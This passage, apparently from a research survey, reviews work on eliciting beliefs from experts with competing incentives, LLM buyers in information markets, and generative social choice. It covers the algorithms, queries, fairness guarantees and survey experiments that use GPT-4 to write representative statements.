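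Two other papers deal with people who have reasons to mislead or to withhold information. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) consider a city that asks experts how likely a flood is before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some of the experts may own property that the barriers would devalue, or have ties to a construction company. The paper proves that if the decision depends at all on such experts' reports, no finite budget for rewarding accuracy can rule out manipulation. The city can limit the damage by concentrating the rewards where a report affects the decision most, and by asking more experts.

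Bribes, by contrast, become unprofitable when rewards are high enough. In one example, the city spends between $30 million and $130 million and a construction company earns 5% of that. A total reward budget of $5 million for 20 experts is then enough to prevent bribery. Wüthrich and colleagues also simulated loan decisions using data from 79 loans to farmers in Uganda, but the study that produced the data did not use their payment scheme.

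*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that buyers can't judge information without seeing it, while sellers can't show it without giving it away. In its simulated market, a language model reads passages for the buyer and decides which to pay for, and the software erases the rest from the model's memory. GPT-4 bought only the passage known to answer the question 17% more often when it could read the passages than when it saw only their titles. Inspection also improved the answers that a weaker model, Llama 2, wrote from the passages it bought, as judged by GPT-4. The scheme relies on the market's operator controlling the buyers' software, since sellers have no other assurance that declined passages are erased.

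## Generative social choice and the chatbot survey

The algorithms for Polis can only choose among comments that participants have already written, so they can't choose a compromise that nobody has thought of, even if most people would have accepted it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) give the Brexit referendum as an example. The ballot offered only the status quo or a clean break, so nobody could vote for anything in between, however popular it might have been. A question such as how chatbots should behave is even harder to put on a ballot, because people answer in free text and there is no initial list of options.

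Wüthrich and his six co-authors proposed that a language model write the options. Because nobody has voted on these new statements, the model also has to predict what each participant would think of them. Social choice theory is mostly about guarantees, which language models don't come with, so the researchers first proved what an algorithm achieves if the model answers certain queries perfectly, and then tested how well a real model answers them.

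The paper doesn't record who did what, so Wüthrich's own part in it is unknown. The acknowledgments mention only his Swiss funding.

### Two queries and a stricter condition

The theory assumes that every person has a rating for every possible statement, including those that nobody has written yet. The algorithm can't see these ratings directly, but it can make two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query takes a person and a statement, and returns the rating this person would give it.
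- A generative query takes a group and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

The generative query looks for a statement that suits one person perfectly when r = 1, and for one that the least satisfied member can accept when r equals the size of the group.

The slate has to satisfy a new condition, balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, there must be a way to assign each person to one statement on the slate such that

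- each statement has n/k people, rounded up or down, and
- no group of at least n/k people could point to a possible statement that all of them rate at θ or higher, while all of them rate their assigned statements below θ. This must hold for every value of θ.

Ordinary justified representation considers only approvals and lets any number of people share a statement. Suppose a slate has three places, and 70 of 100 people approve one set of statements while the other 30 approve another. A slate with one statement from the larger side and two from the smaller has justified representation, because everyone approves at least one statement on it. But under the balanced condition, a statement can represent at most 34 people, so at least 36 of the 70 are assigned to statements they reject. That is more than a third of the electorate, so the slate fails the balanced condition.

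The new balanced condition also favors specific statements over vague ones. Suppose a slate has room for two statements and must represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and there are two vague statements that both people rate 2. The ratings version of extended justified representation adds up each person's ratings across the slate, so it favors the vague pair, which gives each person 4 points instead of 3. The balanced condition requires the specific pair. Fish and colleagues wanted this because readers would learn little about what people think from a slate of inoffensive statements.

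Without the common threshold θ, there is sometimes no acceptable slate. Suppose one person rates statements A, B and C at 2, 0 and 1, a second rates them at 1, 2 and 0, and a third at 0, 1 and 2. Three other people rate three other statements in the same pattern. If the slate has three places, one trio gets at most one of its statements, say A. The second and third person in that trio would then both prefer B, and two people out of six are enough to claim a place. The same problem arises if the statement is B or C. The threshold rules out this objection because the second person already rates A at 1, which is as high as the third person rates B.

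### The algorithm with six people

Suppose six people want two statements about chatbots, so that each statement represents three people. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and for simplicity there are only three possible statements.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Finn | Third-highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ask before remembering anything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B: never bend the facts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
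| C: personalize with care | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The algorithm first makes a generative query for all six people with r = 3. This returns A, whose third-highest rating is the greatest. The algorithm then uses discriminative queries to identify A's three strongest supporters, Ada, Ben and Cleo, assigns them to A and sets them aside. Among the other three people, the third-highest rating is 0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so the algorithm selects B second.

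The last statement has to suit everyone who is left. If Finn had given B only 1 point, the vague statement C would have won the second round, even though Eve rates B at 4.

The result always satisfies the condition. If three people all rate some statement X at θ or higher, all three are still available at the start of the first round in which the algorithm sets one of them aside. X is therefore a candidate in that round, with a third-highest rating of at least θ. The winning statement's third-highest rating must be at least as high, so its three strongest supporters all rate it at θ or higher. One of them belongs to the original group, so the condition holds for that group. The same argument works for any n and k, with n/k in place of three.

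### When the model can't read everyone's views

A generative query has to include the views of everybody in the group. In 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one participant's views can easily use hundreds. Fish and colleagues therefore asked what happens if each query can cover only some of the people.

In the worst case, the guarantee fails. Suppose 100 people are to be represented by five statements, and a query can cover at most 16 people. All 100 would approve one particular statement, but for any 16 people there is also a statement that only they approve. A query about those 16 can return either statement, since all 16 approve both. If queries always return the narrower one, five statements satisfy at most 80 people, and the remaining 20 are just enough to be entitled to one of the five statements.

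Even with larger queries that cover 300 people each, any algorithm needs at least about 97 million generative queries to guarantee representation for 2,400 people with ten statements.

These examples are contrived, because real opinions don't come with a separate statement for every random set of people. The paper uses the VC dimension, a standard quantity from learning theory, to measure how finely statements can separate people. It is the size d of the largest set of people in which every subset has a statement that all its members, and nobody else in the set, rate above a threshold. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements closer to their own position, d is 4.

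When d is finite, the algorithm can draw a random sample in each round, drop the people already assigned, and make the generative query for the rest of the sample. Discriminative queries, which involve one person at a time, still cover everyone. The sample has to be of order

k⁴(d + log(k/δ))

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so the method could in principle handle a whole country. But for five statements, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula already gives about 12,000 people, before a further constant factor. That makes it a result about how the method scales, and not much use for a survey of 100.

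### Asking 100 people about chatbots

OpenAI funded the work through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" grant program, which supported experiments with public input on how AI should behave. Fish and colleagues focused their survey on one of the questions OpenAI had raised, namely how far assistants like ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes.

On November 1 and 2, 2023, they recruited 100 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, with a mix of ages, genders and races close to the population's. Participants first considered three scenarios. In one, a woman who has mentioned nausea and fatigue asks a chatbot which wine goes with fish, and the question is whether it should bring up a possible pregnancy. Participants then described the trade-offs of personalization in their own words, proposed rules for it, and argued for and against their rules. Finally, they rated how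 well each of six example statements captured their full opinion, from "not at all" (0) to "perfectly" (4). GPT-4 had written these statements without access to anyone's answers.

For discriminative queries, the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's answers and ratings, followed by a new statement, and had it continue the text with a rating. Their prediction was the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which makes ties very unlikely. If the model gave 3 and 4 equal probability, the prediction was 3.5.

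They tested the predictions by hiding one of a person's six ratings at a time, which gave 600 cases. Most predictions were within one step of the real rating, though they leaned toward the middle of the scale. A uniform lean doesn't matter to the algorithm, which uses only the order of the ratings. However, the test pools all six statements, and some were much more popular than others. Predictions based only on each statement's general popularity would also have done fairly well, so the result doesn't show how much GPT-4 had learned about each individual.

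Generative queries were harder. With a single prompt, the output depended on the wording and on the order of the participants, barely responded to r, and tended to be bland when the group was large. So the researchers generated several candidate statements per round. Some came from a prompt containing summaries of everyone's views, one from the views of five random people, and others from clusters of like-minded people, each built by picking someone at random and adding those GPT-4 predicted would agree with them most. The discriminative query then chose the best candidate. In 50 trials with 40 people each, the clusters produced better statements than any other single source, but choosing the best from all sources worked better still. The scores used in this comparison were GPT-4's own predictions, since the first 100 participants never saw the statements it wrote for them.

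The five statements on the final slate each gave a "most important rule", a reason and an example. The rules were:

1. Give users control over the extent of personalization and the data they supply.
2. Let users choose whether the chatbot remembers their data.
3. Put privacy and data security first.
4. Avoid false or misleading information.
5. Emphasize privacy and require consent for collecting data.

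Four of the five statements are about privacy and control. This surprised the researchers, who then labeled the original answers by hand. They found that 72 of the 100 participants had raised at least one of the two themes, although the introductory material had suggested neither. A proportional slate should repeat themes that much of the population shares, so the repetition is not a malfunction, but readers learn less from this slate than they would from five different views.

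A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. Seventy-five said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", 18 said "mostly", and seven chose a lower rating. Nobody preferred a different statement to the one they were assigned.

These numbers are high partly because the statements are easy to agree with, since few people want a chatbot to mislead them. In the first survey, 49 of 100 people gave a perfect rating to an example statement that GPT-4 had written without any input from participants. It said that users should always be able to opt out. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because people in the first had spent much longer thinking about the topic. Still, a score of 75 for the best match out of five is less impressive next to 49 for a single generic statement.

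The latest version of the paper replaces the chatbot survey with one on abortion policy. It again used 100 people to produce five statements and another 100 to rate them. Of the second group, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by their assigned statement, and only one felt less than "well" represented. The rating scale has different labels, so the 84 can't be compared directly with the earlier 93. The new survey is better evidence than the old one because Americans disagree about abortion far more than the participants disagreed about privacy, so a slate of bland statements would be less likely to satisfy them. It is unclear whether a journal has published this version.

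### What happens when the model is wrong

The proof assumes perfect queries, which no language model provides. A model may misjudge what a person would say, or miss a statement that would have suited many people better. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that this gives the model a new kind of control over the agenda. The model, instead of the organizers, decides what is on the ballot, and nobody can see how it weighs one opinion against another.

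The second survey answers part of the objection, because a new sample would probably have rejected opinions that GPT-4 had invented. It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 missed a statement that people would have preferred, since they can rate only the statements they are shown. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a statement, but they show that it would need a lot of support from a small group. Only 25 people in the chatbot survey were less than perfectly represented, and a missing statement would have to be better for 20 of them to violate the condition.

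Two of Wüthrich's co-authors later studied how errors affect the guarantee in a paper he did not work on, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025). It describes the errors with four numbers. Predicted ratings may be off by up to β. The statement the model writes may have only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have, and these supporters may like it up to δ levels less than they should. The model may also search only among statements no longer than a fraction μ of the word limit.

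The limit on words is new as well. The user sets a total length for the slate instead of a number of statements, and each group can claim a share in proportion to its size. With 80 people and 160 words, each person's share is two words, so 20 people can claim a statement of 40 words. The algorithm starts at the highest rating and looks for statements of different lengths, each supported at that level by enough people for their combined shares to cover its length. When it finds no more, it moves down a level.

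With errors, a group has a guaranteed claim only if it is 1/(γμ) times the normal size, and its members may end up with statements 2β + δ levels worse than the one they agree on. The prediction error counts twice because the algorithm can overrate the statement a person gets and underrate the alternative. Suppose β and δ are both 1, γ and μ are both 0.8, and ratings run from 1 to 6. The group of 20 in the example would then need 32 people, and the guarantee would allow a loss of three levels, so members who all rate a shared statement 6 could each end up with one they rate 3.

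A cleverer algorithm can't do much better. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no algorithm with these queries can guarantee a loss smaller than 2β + δ, even if all statements have the same length. For the size of the group, the best possible factor is at least

(1/μ) × s/(sγ + 1)

where s is the number of statements on the slate. With the same γ and μ, this is 1.25 for five statements and 1.47 for twenty, while the algorithm achieves 1.56. So there is some room for improvement with short slates and very little with long ones. Beyond that, only a more accurate model helps.

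The algorithm doesn't require the size of the errors as an input, which helps because γ is practically impossible to measure for real opinions. Measuring it would require finding the best of all possible statements and counting its supporters, a task the model is used to approximate. The theorem shows that small errors do limited damage, but a city council can't use it to determine how representative its particular slate is.

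In simulations with artificial opinions, where the exact answers are known, the slates were much better than the worst case. Boehmer and colleagues also built a working system with GPT-4o and tried it on three sets of drug reviews and on a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The system needs only some text from each person and no example ratings. Its average rating ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 out of 6 across the datasets, while the best of four simpler methods reached 3.06 to 3.28. One of those methods was to ask GPT-4o for the whole slate in a single prompt.

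However, GPT-4o rather than people rated these slates, using a different prompt that made it reason step by step. The researchers wanted the rater to be independent of the system's predictor, and found that the two had a fairly low correlation. That makes the comparison fairer, but both are supposed to estimate the same people's opinions, so at least one must be estimating them badly.

### Building fairness into each word

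Blair and Larson try to avoid the black box by applying social choice while the model generates text. They represent each person by a language model that has been given that person's opinion, and treat a statement as a path through a tree where each branch is a choice of next token. A person's utility for a statement is the probability that their model would generate it, which is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token.

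Their method with a guarantee produces the lottery over complete statements that maximizes the product of everyone's expected utilities. If two people want statement X, a third wants Y, and each gives the other statement almost no probability, the lottery chooses X about two-thirds of the time and Y one-third. No group could use its proportional share of the probability to make some of its members better off and none worse off. Once the tree is known, one can compute the lottery exactly, without trusting a model to follow an instruction about fairness.

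The difficulty is the size of the tree. Blair and Larson demonstrated the guarantee with artificial preferences instead of real text, using three choices at each of four steps, which makes 81 sequences. A 50-token statement with three choices per step would have about 7 × 10²³ sequences. The lottery also selects only one statement, so a minority that loses the draw goes unrepresented, whereas a slate can represent it every time.

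For real text, Blair and Larson search for the one statement that gives the least satisfied person the highest possible utility. Their search did better by this measure than several other methods, including the Habermas Machine, a system for writing consensus statements that Parkes also helped develop. But the measure is again a model's estimate. The probability a model assigns to a text depends on its length and phrasing as well as its content, and every extra token lowers it. Blair and Larson have made the writing step more transparent than Fish and colleagues did, but they still have to assume that a model given someone's opinion will assign higher probability to the statements that person would endorse.
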